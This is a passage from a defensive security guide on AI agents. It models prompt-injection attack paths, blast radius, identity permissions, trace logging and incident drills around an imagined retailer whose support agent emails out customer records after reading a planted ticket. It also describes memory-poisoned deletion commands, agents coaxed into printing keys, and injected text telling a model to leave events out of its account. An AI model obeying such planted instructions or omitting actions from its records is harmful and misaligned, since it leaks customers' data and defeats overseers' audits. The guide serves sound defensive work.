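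Dependence lowered the chance of route A because, if a model either always or never follows a text, asking it a hundred questions gives the attacker only one real attempt. Here dependence raises the chance, since two safeguards that always fail together protect the retailer no better than one.

The size of the overlap can also depend on the route. Suppose the filter and the email check both get their answers from the retailer's inference server. A planted ticket has to fool each of them, but an attacker who controls the server through route B can make both return "safe". The 0.035 figure applies only to route A, because on route B the two safeguards could fail together every time. A fixed rule in the email system, such as a list of permitted recipients, would not share this weakness because it doesn't use a model.

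Testers can measure the overlap directly by sending the same planted texts through both safeguards and counting those that get past both. With 200 texts and a failure rate of 0.1 for each safeguard, about two texts would get past both if the failures were independent, and about seven if 30% of failures had shared causes. Testers need to keep the result for each text, because if they only know that each safeguard missed 20, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 20.

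Banerjee and colleagues calculate the success rates in *Cascade* the same way, multiplying the chance of causing a memory fault in the safety filter, the chance that the fault makes the filter pass a harmful request, and the chance that the main model then answers it. The product is between 57% and 77%, depending on the method. They took the memory-fault rates from other researchers' experiments and did not measure the whole chain. In one version, the second and third steps each succeed 82% of the time, which gives 67% for both if they are independent. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 64% to 82%, depending on how often the same requests succeed at both steps. The calculation also leaves out an earlier step, which disables a component that rewrites users' requests, and so treats that step as certain to succeed.

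*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also multiplies the probabilities of an attack's steps. It acknowledges that the resulting model cannot be used to estimate how likely one step is to succeed given that another has succeeded. Defenders need that estimate to know whether two safeguards fail together.

### Are the numbers worth having?

The 0.02 chance of accepting a malicious file is a guess. Someone could reasonably object that multiplying guesses produces another guess that looks more precise, and that managers will remember "0.0095" but not that it came from guesses.

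The difficulty remains even with published research. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) collects success rates for prompt injection and memory poisoning that range from 24% to 98%, and warns against combining them into one number. The studies used different agents and defences, and some measured different stages. One attack got its text stored in 95% of cases and led to a harmful action in 70%. The 70% already includes the storage step, so a reviewer who multiplied it by the retailer's 0.9 chance of ingestion would count that step twice.

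Small changes to a system can also change a rate greatly. In *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), agents accepted false data from a poisoned database 100% of the time when it was their only source. When they could also consult a second tool that contradicted the data, the rate fell to between 0% and 25%. The test used three models and a sample of ten, and the contradiction was unusually clear, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other systems. The result still shows why the retailer should be wary of using a rate measured on someone else's agent.

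Treating attacks as random events is also a problem because attackers choose their targets and methods, and can keep revising a text that fails. A rate measured with last year's texts may be a poor estimate of the rate for next month's texts.

The alternative is to find which outcomes are reachable, without using probabilities. Ou and colleagues built this into MulVAL as "hypothetical analysis", which checks whether an attacker could reach protected data if any one or two programs had an undiscovered flaw. On a simulated network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, the check took 12 seconds for one unknown flaw and 273 seconds for two.

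The retailer can do the same by assuming that any model will follow any planted text it reads. Suppose someone proposes letting the email tool write only to the customer on the open ticket. This would have stopped the kettle leak, but a reviewer checking reachability would find a way around it. The attacker can open a ticket as a customer and put the instruction in their own message, which makes the attacker's address the permitted one. The retailer must therefore also limit which records the agent can read. The reviewer can find this gap without estimating any probabilities, and might miss it if they focus on refining the estimate for route A.

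However, a team cannot rank repairs by reachability alone. Routes A and B are both reachable, and so is nearly everything else if the reviewer assumes enough unknown flaws. A team with time for only one repair this week needs some idea of which route is more likely.

Rough figures can often answer that question even when the absolute numbers are unreliable. Sheyner and colleagues compared two improvements using detection rates that they admit were arbitrary. In their example, an intruder had a 0.2 chance of reaching the goal undetected. Monitoring the traffic between the two computers reduced this to 0.025, while monitoring activity on the target computer reduced it only to 0.16. The first improvement would remain better under many other assumptions, but 0.025 shouldn't be treated as the real risk.

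The same is true of the paths through the retailer's store. Route A comes out 90 times as likely as route B whether the model's responses are independent or always the same, because both routes share the uncertain final steps, which cancel out. The comparison depends only on the chance of the text getting into the store, which is 0.9 for the ticket and 0.01 for the model file. Even if the retailer had underestimated the chance of accepting a malicious file by a factor of ten, route A would still be nine times as likely. This ranking covers only the emailed records, not what the attacker could reach from the machine that route B also gives them.

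Route B's shortcut makes the order less certain, because it doesn't depend on retrieval or on the model following planted text. If the shortcut always works, route B reaches its ceiling of 0.01, which is still below route A's 0.09. But if the model follows only one planted text in 100, instead of one in ten, route A falls to 0.009. That is below route B's ceiling, so the order could reverse. The retailer should therefore test how the model responds to differently worded instructions before it tries to refine the 0.02.

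## Mapping the blast radius of an agent

An attack graph works backwards from one harm, so a graph of how customer records could be emailed out leaves out everything else the same attacker could do. To find the rest, a reviewer assumes that a component is already compromised and works forwards from it. The component's *blast radius* is everything an attacker who controlled it could read, change or trigger.

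The reviewer can calculate this from a directed graph whose nodes are identities, tools, data stores and agents. An edge from A to B means that whoever controls A can read, change or trigger B. The blast radius of a starting node *s* is the set of other nodes that a path of edges leads to:

BR(s) = {v ≠ s : there is a path from s to v}

As in the reachability check on the attack graph, the map assumes that an agent will follow any planted text it reads.

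### Building the map

1. List the identities. Include every service account, stored key and human login that the agent can use, along with its tools, the data stores and the other agents nearby.
2. Work out what each identity can really do once group memberships, inherited roles and shared logins are added together.
3. Add an edge for anything a tool can trigger. A refund starts a bank payment, and an email to the help desk's own address may open a new ticket.
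4. Add an edge wherever one agent's output becomes another agent's input, whether through a message, a shared folder or a wiki.
5. Compute the reach. Start with the compromised node, add every node that its edges lead to, then do the same for the new nodes until a round adds nothing.

In step 2, each kind of permission needs its own edges. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a paper on agents that pass permissions to each other, formally defines a separate graph for each right. An identity holds the right if a path leads to it from the original owner. For *N* identities below the owner, each graph has *N*² possible edges, so a company with 100 agents has 10,000 possible hand-overs for every right. That is too many to guess, so the reviewer has to read the edges from live configurations.

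Step 4 is the easiest to skip, because no permission system lists those edges. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through a common standard called the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP). *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) counted 121 MCP servers with a tool that takes in outside content, 149 with a tool that reads private data, and 89 with a tool that can reach the network. Only two servers had all three kinds of tool. A reviewer who checked one server at a time would find almost nothing wrong, but an agent connected to three servers could have all three kinds even if each server offered only one.

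Agents also hand work to each other directly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that authority often passes from one agent to the next without anyone narrowing it. An agent whose only job is to summarise documents should not inherit permission to change them. The map should record which permissions are passed on with each hand-over.

### The support assistant's reach

| From | To | Why the edge exists |
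|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Customer database | Its account can query every record |
| Support agent | Email | It can send to any address |
| Support agent | Refunds | It can issue up to $200 at a time |
| Support agent | Wiki, reading | It looks up company policies there |
| Support agent | Wiki, writing | It has an editing tool |
| Wiki, writing | Finance agent | The finance agent reads the pages |
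| Wiki, writing | HR agent | The HR agent reads the pages |
| Finance agent | Invoices | Its own permissions |
| HR agent | Payroll | Its own permissions |

The first round reaches four resources: the database, email, refunds and the wiki, which counts once although it has two edges. The second adds the finance and HR agents, and the third adds invoices and payroll. The total is eight, and the support agent has no permission on half of them.

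If the retailer removes the agent's write access to the wiki, the reach returns to four, which still includes the wiki because the agent can read it. A map with a single edge for "has access to the wiki" would wrongly show the finance agent as still within reach, because that edge would remain.

The count excludes the retrieval store because it feeds only the support agent and so leads to no new nodes. The store is included when the map starts at the inference host. An attacker on the host can write to the store and alter the support agent's tool calls, so the host reaches the store, the support agent and the same eight nodes, or ten in all. Removing the agent's write access cuts this to six. But if the finance and HR agents turned out to use the same inference server, the host would reach them without the wiki, and removing that access would not shorten the host's list.

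Other starting points may matter more than the agent. Any staff member who can edit the wiki has a path to payroll, and so does anyone who steals that person's login. Removing the support agent's editing tool leaves these paths open.

The number of nodes also depends on how finely the reviewer draws the map. The customer database is one node here, but it could be drawn as 50,000. Node counts are useful for comparing two versions of the same map, such as before and after a repair. They don't show that one company is safer than another, or that losing one node is as bad as losing another.

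### Size, time and reversibility

To turn reach into an estimate of harm, the reviewer needs to know how much each action can do, how fast the agent can repeat it, and how long it could go on before anyone noticed. Say the agent can issue 60 refunds an hour and an attack starts in the evening, 14 hours before staff look at the accounts:

$200 × 60 per hour × 14 hours = $168,000

A cap of $2,000 a day would stop the payments after ten refunds, or ten minutes. The cap has to be in the refund system, where the agent cannot change it. If the 14 hours run from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. and the cap resets at midnight, the attacker can take $2,000 before midnight and another $2,000 after. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period prevents this. Honest customers may have to wait for their refunds once the cap is reached, but an alert at that point would also cut the time before anyone notices the attack from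 14 hours to ten minutes.

The same arithmetic applies to data. If one query can return the whole database, the attacker gets 50,000 records in a single step. If each query returns one record and the database allows 60 queries an hour, the attacker can get only 840 records in 14 hours.

Staff can undo some of these harms. They can restore a wiki page from its history, but this does not undo the decisions that other agents made while the false version was up. They can correct a payroll entry until payday and may recover part of a refund, but nobody can recall customer records that have reached a stranger's inbox.

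Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, combine these considerations in a risk score for each action an agent proposes:

risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, impact scope)

The survey calls blast radius *impact scope*. Its graph-based definition, taken from earlier work on security graphs, is the set of all resource nodes that a subject can reach in a permission graph. For the support assistant, a graph that held only permissions would give four. The survey also allows for tracing the flow of data, which would find all eight.

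Taking the maximum keeps one serious property from disappearing in an average. An email that discloses one customer's medical complaint has a tiny scope, but might score 0.9 for confidentiality and 1.0 for irreversibility. Its risk is 1.0, while an average that included a scope of 0.1 would be 0.67. But an action with one bad property gets the same score as an action with three. Shi and colleagues then permit an action only if trust in the agent's sources and plan, divided by the risk, exceeds a threshold. Their survey's definitions are more useful than its numbers, because they assigned the scores in their two case studies rather than measuring them, and they give the number of papers surveyed as more than 200 in one place and 87 or 81 in others.

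A cumulative budget is a more general form of the refund cap. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives every resource a weight between 0 and 1 for the damage it could do, and gives each session a budget. An agent can reach a resource only if it has permission and the remaining budget covers the resource's weight. When one agent delegates to another, the second gets no more permissions than the first and inherits what the first has already spent. Muruaga proves that under these rules the blast radius never grows from one delegation to the next.

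The proof does not cover the wiki, because the support agent never delegates anything to the finance agent, which has its own permissions and only reads a page. Muruaga also assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions, but a planted wiki page can remain until another agent reads it the next morning. The reach can therefore still double from four to eight even when formal delegation is narrow.

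Muruaga's design addresses another weakness better because it can forbid combinations of actions, such as the database query and outside email in the kettle incident. In tests that inserted the attacker's tool call directly, bypassing the model's own resistance, the rate of data theft in the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 75–100% to zero. Useful work completed also fell, by 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points. Muruaga is an independent researcher who tested his own software, and the result depends on someone having listed the forbidden combinations in advance.

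### PRISM's measure and method

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, measure blast radius as a percentage and then search for the set of tools that makes it smallest. Their formula is

BR(m, e) = |Reach(e, m) ∩ H| / |H|

Here *m* is the set of tools the agent may use, *e* is the tool through which the attacker gets in, and *H* is the set of high-risk tools, meaning those with irreversible effects or a way to send data out. Reach(e, m) is the set of tools in *m* that can be reached by a path from *e*. The formula gives the share of high-risk tools the attacker can reach from *e*. Since an attacker will pick the best way in, the score for *m* is the highest value over all possible entry tools.

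Two rules determine where the edges go. The first uses the tools' published descriptions and adds an edge if one tool returns something of the right type to be a required input of another. The second uses recordings of the agent at work and adds an edge if text from one tool's output appears often enough in a later tool's input.

The support agent has four tools. Three of them, which send email, edit the wiki and issue refunds, would be high-risk under the labels used for two of the paper's three benchmarks. The fourth queries the database and would be low-risk under those labels because it only reads, even though it can read 50,000 records. Suppose a query returns email addresses and order numbers, which the email and refund tools need. An attacker who gets in through the query tool can then reach two of the three high-risk tools, so the blast radius is 67%. If the retailer withdraws the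 email tool, the blast radius falls to 33%. The denominator stays at three so that the two figures can be compared.

Luo and colleagues test which tools an agent can do without by resetting a sandbox, removing a tool, running the task again and recording how far the success rate falls. In one case, an operations assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Success fell from 93% to 5% without the tool for reading cloud files, and to 8% without the tool for creating issues. Removing the command-line terminal made no measurable difference, although the agent had used it in 31% of the runs. When it was missing, the agent read copies of the logs instead. Once the unneeded tools were removed, an attacker who had poisoned the logs could reach only one high-risk ability, creating issues.

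Trying every combination of 47 tools would take far too many runs, so the researchers trained a model on 512 sandbox runs per benchmark to predict whether a task would succeed with a given set of tools. They grouped similar tasks into roles, about seven on average. For each role, they searched for tool sets that kept the predicted success rate above a minimum and gave an attacker the poorest options for entry. An administrator can then choose among several candidate sets.

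They tested the method on 325 tasks and 160 tools from three benchmarks.

| Method | Tasks completed | Tools available on average | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool allowed | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
| Roles based on past tool calls (RoleMiner) | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% |
| Hand-written policies (Progent) | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

The agent completed almost as many tasks after losing four-fifths of its tools, and the difference of 1.2 percentage points was not statistically significant. In a separate test with 486 prompt injections, the agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 6.1% of cases, down from 58.2%. With Progent, the rate was 20.5%. Luo and colleagues wrote the Progent policies themselves, and a team that knew its own system well might have written tighter ones.

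Another variant shows why counting tools is not enough. Without the step that considers the attacker's best entry point, task success hardly changed, at 77.8%, but the blast radius rose to 27.3%.

They also compared the graph with what was actually reachable in 200 random combinations of tools and entry points. The graph contained 93.8% of the tools that were reached, and listed 0.7 tools too many on average. The extra tools came mainly from connections where the data types matched but the link made no sense. At the retailer, for example, a customer's name and a wiki page are both text, so a crude rule would connect the query tool to the editing tool and raise the blast radius to 100%. The graph missed seven cases, all involving a credential that the agent had passed along in ordinary prose. Those errors are more serious, because a defender who trusts the map will leave the route open.

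The benchmarks are simulations, and the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. A more capable model might find ways to connect tools that these did not. The method has been tried only on single agents, so it would not find the route from the retailer's wiki to payroll. The experiment with missing tools is still worth copying, since the retailer could run it by hand on an agent with four tools.

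### Agents and blueprints in Microsoft Entra

Companies use Microsoft Entra to manage logins and permissions, and it now also issues identities to AI agents. BloodHound Enterprise, a commercial product from the security company SpecterOps, maps the routes by which control of one identity can lead to control of another. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes an extension that adds agents to that map. Shamir is head of research and development at SpecterOps, so this is a vendor's account of its own product.

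According to Shamir, the extension maps Entra's agent identities and who controls them, agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and the automated workflows they start, and parts of Microsoft's Foundry platform for AI applications. It then connects the agents to the roles and cloud resources already on the map.

The graph's most useful edge is "acts as". For example, a Copilot Studio agent can be set up to use its builder's login. An employee with few permissions can then use the agent to reach whatever the builder can reach. If the agent is public, an anonymous caller can do the same.

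Shamir says the extension adds this edge only after confirming that the agent uses someone else's login. It leaves out several relationships it cannot yet collect reliably, including who shares a connection, who may run certain workflows, and much of Foundry. Leaving these out keeps false routes off the map, but an agent may have no edges only because the extension does not fully cover it. He reports no test of how many real routes the extension finds.

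A reviewer could also easily overlook Entra's *agent identity blueprints*, the templates from which a company creates agent identities. According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent identity has no credentials of its own; these are all on the blueprint, which can impersonate it. *Entra Agent ID* (2026), by the security vendor Datadog Security Labs, points out that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can log in as every agent created from it, including agents in other organisations that use the same blueprint.

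Microsoft applies its limit of 250 agents per blueprint in each organisation only to outside platforms that create agents under their own permissions. Agents from Copilot Studio and Foundry are exempt, so a reviewer should count the identities rather than treat Datadog's figure of "up to 250" as a maximum.

An agent's permissions can also be hard to see. An administrator can grant permissions once and let all the agents from a blueprint inherit them, but Datadog Security Labs found that inherited permissions do not appear on the individual agents. Microsoft lets a blueprint pass on permissions from up to 10 applications, with up to 40 from each if the administrator lists them one by one, so an agent could have 400 permissions that its own page does not show.

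Microsoft bars agents from the most powerful roles, such as Global Administrator. But Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) found that an agent could become an Exchange Administrator or a Windows 365 Administrator, and the latter can manage security groups. In July 2026, Datadog Security Labs reported that an agent could also hold permissions to change the login credentials of any user in the organisation. On the map, one such permission adds an edge from the agent to every employee's account.

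If the retailer had created its support, finance and HR agents from one blueprint, that blueprint would reach nine nodes: the three agents, the database, email, the wiki, refunds, invoices and payroll. Removing the support agent's write access to the wiki would still leave all nine within reach, because the attacker could log in directly as the HR agent. Separate blueprints with separate credentials would fix this. Microsoft advises against reusing a credential across unrelated blueprints and recommends separating development, testing and live systems in the same way.

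### Granted permissions and observed behaviour

A reviewer can draw the edges from configuration, which shows what each identity may do, or from logs, which show what it has done. The two maps can differ widely. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. *SkillScope* (2026) examined agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load, and confirmed excess privileges in 6,590 of 68,312, or about 10%. These studies examined different things and used different definitions, so their figures can't be averaged into a typical rate.

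For blast radius, the unused permissions count in full. An attacker isn't restricted to what the agent did last month.

| What the map should include | Granted permissions | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A permission that nobody has used | Shown | Missing |
| An undocumented tool server | Missing | Shown if its traffic passes a logging point |
| A user's rights that an agent borrows | Listed under the user | Shown if the log names both the agent and the user |
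| An exposed secret | Missing | Missing until someone uses it |
| A software flaw | Missing | Missing until someone exploits it |

Undocumented tool servers are a problem because a developer can connect an agent to one in minutes and tell nobody. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) collected 1,328,233 tool descriptions from 17 online marketplaces, so developers have plenty to choose from. That total covers published tools, so it can't show how many servers companies run without a record. The retailer can compare the agent's outgoing connections with its list of approved servers, but a server on the same machine as the agent may never appear in the network logs.

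Borrowed rights are hard to trace because they belong to someone else. Suppose the finance agent uses the finance manager's login. The permission map then shows a powerful manager and an agent with no rights of its own, and the logs may show only that the manager opened an invoice at 3 a.m. Microsoft says that even when agents have their own identities, Entra's audit logs don't separate them from ordinary applications and users by default, so a reviewer has to look up the identifier on each entry.

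Both maps can miss a secret that nobody has used yet. If an employee pastes a database key into a wiki page, the permission map shows what the key opens and who can read the wiki, but it doesn't connect the two. The only way to map that route before an attacker finds it is to search the wiki for keys and add an edge for each one. Even a search may not help with a blueprint from another company. Datadog Security Labs notes that only the publisher can see the blueprint's credentials, and that the customer's sign-in logs reveal a secret only after someone has logged in with it. The customer therefore couldn't see an attacker's spare key until someone used it.

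Logs can also make a tool seem more necessary than it is, like the terminal in PRISM's example. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a test in which six of 11 agents chose tools with unnecessary privileges in over 30% of cases. Luo and colleagues compared how well tool descriptions and past calls identify the tools a task needs. Tool descriptions were correct 89% of the time when they suggested that a tool was necessary, but this method found only 68% of the necessary tools. Counting past calls found 76% of them, but was correct only 62% of the time. So the retailer shouldn't keep a permission merely because the logs show the agent using it.

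*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes joining the two maps by linking each tool's declared purpose to the calls it makes and their effects. In one of its examples, a skill described as a weather lookup also sends local files to an outsider. The description looks harmless, and weather services normally make outgoing connections, so a reviewer has to see both together to notice the mismatch. For the retailer, edges that appear only in the logs are the most urgent to explain, because they show access that nobody recorded granting.

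Software flaws can also greatly widen an agent's blast radius, as a recent one in Entra shows. Microsoft documented its Agent ID Administrator role as managing only agents. In *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, the security vendor Silverfort reported that someone with this role could take over the identity of almost any application in the organisation, including applications with full administrative rights. Microsoft finished releasing the fix on 9 April 2026, about six weeks after Silverfort found the flaw. Until then, even a map that followed Microsoft's documentation correctly would have missed this access.

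A reviewer can account for a flaw that nobody has found by adding a hypothetical edge and recomputing the reach, much as Ou and colleagues did with attack graphs. Suppose the retailer has removed the support agent's write access, but a bug in the wiki still lets the agent edit pages. Its reach goes back up from four to eight. The finance and HR agents should therefore treat wiki pages as untrusted text even after the retailer removes that access.

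## Recording what a later trace will need

A blast-radius map shows what an attacker could have done, but investigators need records made at the time to find out what one actually did. Suppose the retailer discovers the kettle leak three weeks late and has only the email service's log. The log records the time, the outside address and the agent's service account, but nothing about the ticket that caused the email. Staff may have deleted the ticket by then.

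Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Playbook Breaks* that replaying an AI system's input once proves little, so investigators mainly have to reconstruct events from logs. Even repeated reruns require a record of the exact input.

### The minimum record for each layer

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend keeping at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls, retrieval queries, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. These records would cover most of the kettle incident, but not an attack that began in the model file or on the inference host.

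| Layer | What to record | What it helps investigators establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | A hash of every file, including the template; the source; the loading program and its version; the time of each load | Whether the model that answered was the one the retailer had checked |
| Inference server | The software version; the live configuration; every program the host starts; every network connection | Whether anything else ran on the host or used its credential |
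| Retrieval store | For each passage, an identifier, a hash, the source and the writer; for each request, the query and the passages returned | What the model read, who wrote it, and which other requests received it |
| Agent | The full input and output of each pass; tool calls with their arguments and results; the service account and the customer it was serving; any approval | What led to each action, and whose authority the agent used |

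The retailer should calculate the model file's hash at every load. A hash calculated only on the day of the download won't reveal whether someone replaced the file before Tuesday's restart. The retailer should also read the configuration from the running server, because a setup message can give the wrong network address, as NemoClaw's did.

For the store, recording a passage's identifier is not enough if the passage's text can change. Staff might correct a poisoned wiki page before anyone investigates, so the retailer needs to keep the old version as well as its hash. Approval records should include what the approver saw.

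### One identifier for the whole request

Four complete logs are hard to use if nothing connects them. The server may handle several requests in the same second, and the clocks on two machines may differ by more than a second, so matching entries by time can link entries from different requests.

A *trace identifier* solves this problem. The first program to handle a request creates a random value, and every later program copies it into its own log. The record of one operation, such as a search, is a *span*, and all the spans with the same trace identifier form a *trace*. Each span also has its own identifier and that of its parent, the operation that started it, so software can arrange the spans as a tree. The web standards body W3C has defined the headers that carry these values between services. The monitoring company Dash0 explains that the trace identifier stays the same at every hop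 while the parent identifier changes.

OpenTelemetry is an open project that publishes common formats for traces and other monitoring data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define names for a model call, a retrieval and a tool call, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add the run of an agent as a whole. Applied to Wednesday's kettle question, they would produce this trace:

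| Span | What happened | Usual fields | Fields the operator must turn on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | The agent received the question | Agent's name and version, conversation identifier | The messages |
| `retrieval` | The search returned the ticket | Name of the data source | The query and the passages' identifiers |
| `chat` | The model output a database query | Model's name, length of input and output | The full input and output |
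| `execute_tool` | The database returned 400 records | Tool's name | The arguments and the result |
| `chat` | The model output a call to the email tool | Model's name, length of input and output | The full input and output |
| `execute_tool` | The email left the company | Tool's name | The recipient and the text |

With only the usual fields, the retailer could see that the agent searched the store, queried the database and sent an email, but not which ticket the search returned or where the email went.

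OpenTelemetry leaves the content out by default because it is often large and sensitive. An operator can put it in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in each span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data or a large volume, because the separate store can have its own access rules. This suits the retailer, although as of spring 2026 the conventions did not yet define a common format for the references.

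Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If the retailer kept one in ten, it would have a 90% chance of losing the trace of the leak. Security records should therefore include every trace, even if the performance team works from a sample.

The conventions for model calls, retrievals and tool calls also have no standard fields for the service account, an approval or the model file's hash, so the retailer has to add them itself. The conventions do record the model's name, but the name does not show whether someone has replaced the file.

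The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them into their own repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them there by 21 August. Wang also warns that spans do not appear unless the agent's software produces them. According to Greptime (2026), conventions for MCP arrived in version 1.39 and the retrieval span followed in version 1.40. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, but OpenTelemetry says existing software should keep using the older names until the operator opts in to the new ones. Two parts of one stack can therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for the new name will miss records that use the old one.

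### Where the identifier gets lost

If one program fails to pass the identifier on, the next one starts a new trace, and the investigator sees two apparently unrelated requests.

The identifier is easily lost at a queue, which holds work until another program is ready for it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for messaging spans* note that a message may pass through many components between sender and receiver. The headers of the original web request do not travel with it, so the sender has to put the identifier in the message itself.

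With nightly ingestion, the stranger's ticket on Monday, the job that copies it and Wednesday's question each belong to a separate trace. The retailer should store a *provenance record* with each passage rather than extend Monday's trace, because one answer may use ten passages from ten tickets. The record shows where the text came from and who changed it. For a ticket, it would include the ticket number, the submitter, the trace identifier of the submission and the run of the job that copied the ticket. An investigator can then find the passage in Wednesday's trace and follow its provenance record back to Monday's submission.

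An attacker with the inference host's credential could write a passage with a false provenance record. The store should therefore record the writer's identity from the credential used and refuse any identity the writer supplies.

The Model Context Protocol puts the trace identifier for tool calls in a field called `_meta`. It uses W3C's names for the values, since different names in different programs would break the trace. Both the agent and the tool server have to support this. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, adds the identifier to outgoing tool calls, but with version 1 of the protocol's Python package, its server-side support covers only tool servers in the same process. An outside supplier has to log the identifier on its own server, and the retailer may have no right to read that log. The retailer should record the arguments and results of tool calls itself, and agree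 on access to the supplier's logs before an incident.

Calls between agents can use the same method. Cole's proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects other programs to agents, reserves the same field names so that a trace can continue across both protocols. But the support agent never calls the finance agent, which only reads a wiki page that the support agent edited. To connect their traces, the wiki has to store the support agent's trace identifier with each edit, and the finance agent's trace has to record which version of the page it read.

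### Agent-BOM: components and behaviour in one graph

A complete trace shows what an agent did, but not whether the tool it used was the one the retailer had approved. That information is in an inventory, such as the list of a program's components that the software industry calls a *bill of materials* (BOM). *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (May 2026) proposes Agent-BOM, which combines such a list with the record of a run.

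Agent-BOM is a directed graph with two layers. The static layer contains the model, prompts, tools, code and long-term memory. The run-time layer contains the outside input, the agent's goal and context, its reasoning and decisions, and its actions and their results. Edges connect each step to the next, to any component it used, and to other agents it affected. The nodes and edges also have security attributes, such as whether a source is trusted and whether a user confirmed an action.

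In the kettle incident, a path would lead from the ticket through the model's context and decision to the email tool. The ticket would have the attribute "untrusted" and the email would have the attribute "unconfirmed". An audit rule starts at a suspicious node, searches backwards for its origin and forwards for its effects, then checks whether the path meets the conditions for a violation.

The researchers built Agent-BOM as a plugin for OpenClaw, with GPT-5 as the model, and staged four attacks that together covered the ten risks on OWASP's list for agents. In one attack, a message contained a command to delete the agent's working folder, disguised as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule in its long-term memory, then retrieved and ran it in a later session. The graph connected the original message to the deletion across the two sessions. In another attack, the graph traced a tampered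 message from one agent to a second and then a third.

These cases show that the graph can represent long chains, but not how many unfamiliar attacks it would find. The researchers chose the attacks and wrote the rules. They report no detection rate, no count of false alarms during ordinary work, and no figures for storage or delay. They also compared Agent-BOM with nine existing kinds of record on six audit questions. Only Agent-BOM could be used to fully answer all six, but the researchers chose the questions and assigned the ratings.

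Agent-BOM also assumes that the model is uncompromised and that nobody can tamper with the logs. An attacker on the retailer's inference host could violate both assumptions. The researchers had to add recording points inside OpenClaw to capture how it assembled prompts, and they acknowledge that missing records leave gaps in the graph. Shared memory and delayed messages are among the hardest cases, for much the same reason that trace identifiers get lost in them.

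The retailer can apply the main idea without the plugin. It can keep a dated inventory of its model files, prompts and tools, with a hash for each, and have every trace refer to the entries for the ones used in that run.

### Storage, private data and secrets

Text takes up little space. If each pass through the model involves 20 kilobytes of text and each request takes three passes, a million requests need about 60 gigabytes. These figures are illustrative, but the price of storage is unlikely to be the main objection to recording the text.

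Privacy is a bigger problem, because the database's reply in the kettle incident went through the model, so a full log would also contain the 400 leaked records. Meghnagi and colleagues advise treating these logs as an archive of sensitive data, with strict access controls, a limit on how long they are kept, and masking where feasible. The log store also belongs on the blast-radius map, since anyone who can read it can read customers' data.

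Masking can destroy evidence. A filter that blanks out every email address would remove the outside address from the ticket's last line and from the email tool's arguments, so an investigator could no longer see that the same address appears in both. Replacing each address with a code computed from the address and a secret key keeps the match visible, because the same address always gets the same code.

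The time limit has to allow for late discovery. Meghnagi and colleagues give the example of a company that learns attackers have been exploiting a prompt injection for three weeks. If its logs expired after 14 days, it would have lost the records from the first week of the attack. The retailer might keep full text for 90 days and identifiers, hashes and tool names for a year, if privacy law allows. A passage's provenance record should last at least 90 days longer than the passage, because old text can still cause a new incident.

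Logs should identify the credential an agent used by name and never contain the password or key itself. Keys can still get in through other text, as when NVIDIA's testers persuaded agents to print them in the chat. The retailer can scan new log entries for keys and should replace any key it finds, because deleting the entry does not help if someone has already read it.

### Logs that an attacker can change

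An attacker who controls the inference host can edit any log stored there. The host should therefore immediately send each entry to a separate store, using a credential that can add entries but not change or delete them.

A *hash chain* makes later changes visible. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the *n*th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values. If someone edits entry 500, its hash and all the later ones stop matching. An attacker who controls the log store could recalculate them all, so the retailer should also copy the latest hash to another system every minute. The attacker could then make undetected changes only to entries added since the last copy.

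None of this stops a compromised program from writing a false entry. A second record of the same event, from a system the attacker does not control, can reveal it. Suppose the email service sent 41 messages under the support agent's account, but the agent's traces contain only 40. Either someone used the account without the agent, or a trace is missing.

Ordinary code should write the log, never the model, because planted instructions can tell a model to leave something out of its account, as they did in NVIDIA's test with Codex.

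### A drill to test the records

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend at least one discussion exercise based on a prompt injection that steals data through a retrieval store. The retailer can also stage the incident on a separate copy of its system, with invented customers and the same logging as the live one.

1. One tester submits a ticket with an instruction to email an invented customer's record to a test mailbox. After the nightly job has run, the tester asks related questions until the agent obeys. If it never does, the tester replaces one of the model's answers with the required tool calls, since the drill tests the logs and not the model.
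2. The tester deletes the ticket and rebuilds the index, as staff might do before anyone notices a leak.
3. A colleague who has not seen the ticket gets only the time of the email, the address and access to the logs. Within two hours, they have to identify the passage the model read, the ticket it came from, its submitter, the service account, the hash of the loaded model file, and every other request that received the passage.
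4. For each answer, the colleague shows the entries that prove it. "It was probably the nightly job" counts as a failure, and the team notes which field was missing or where the identifier got lost.
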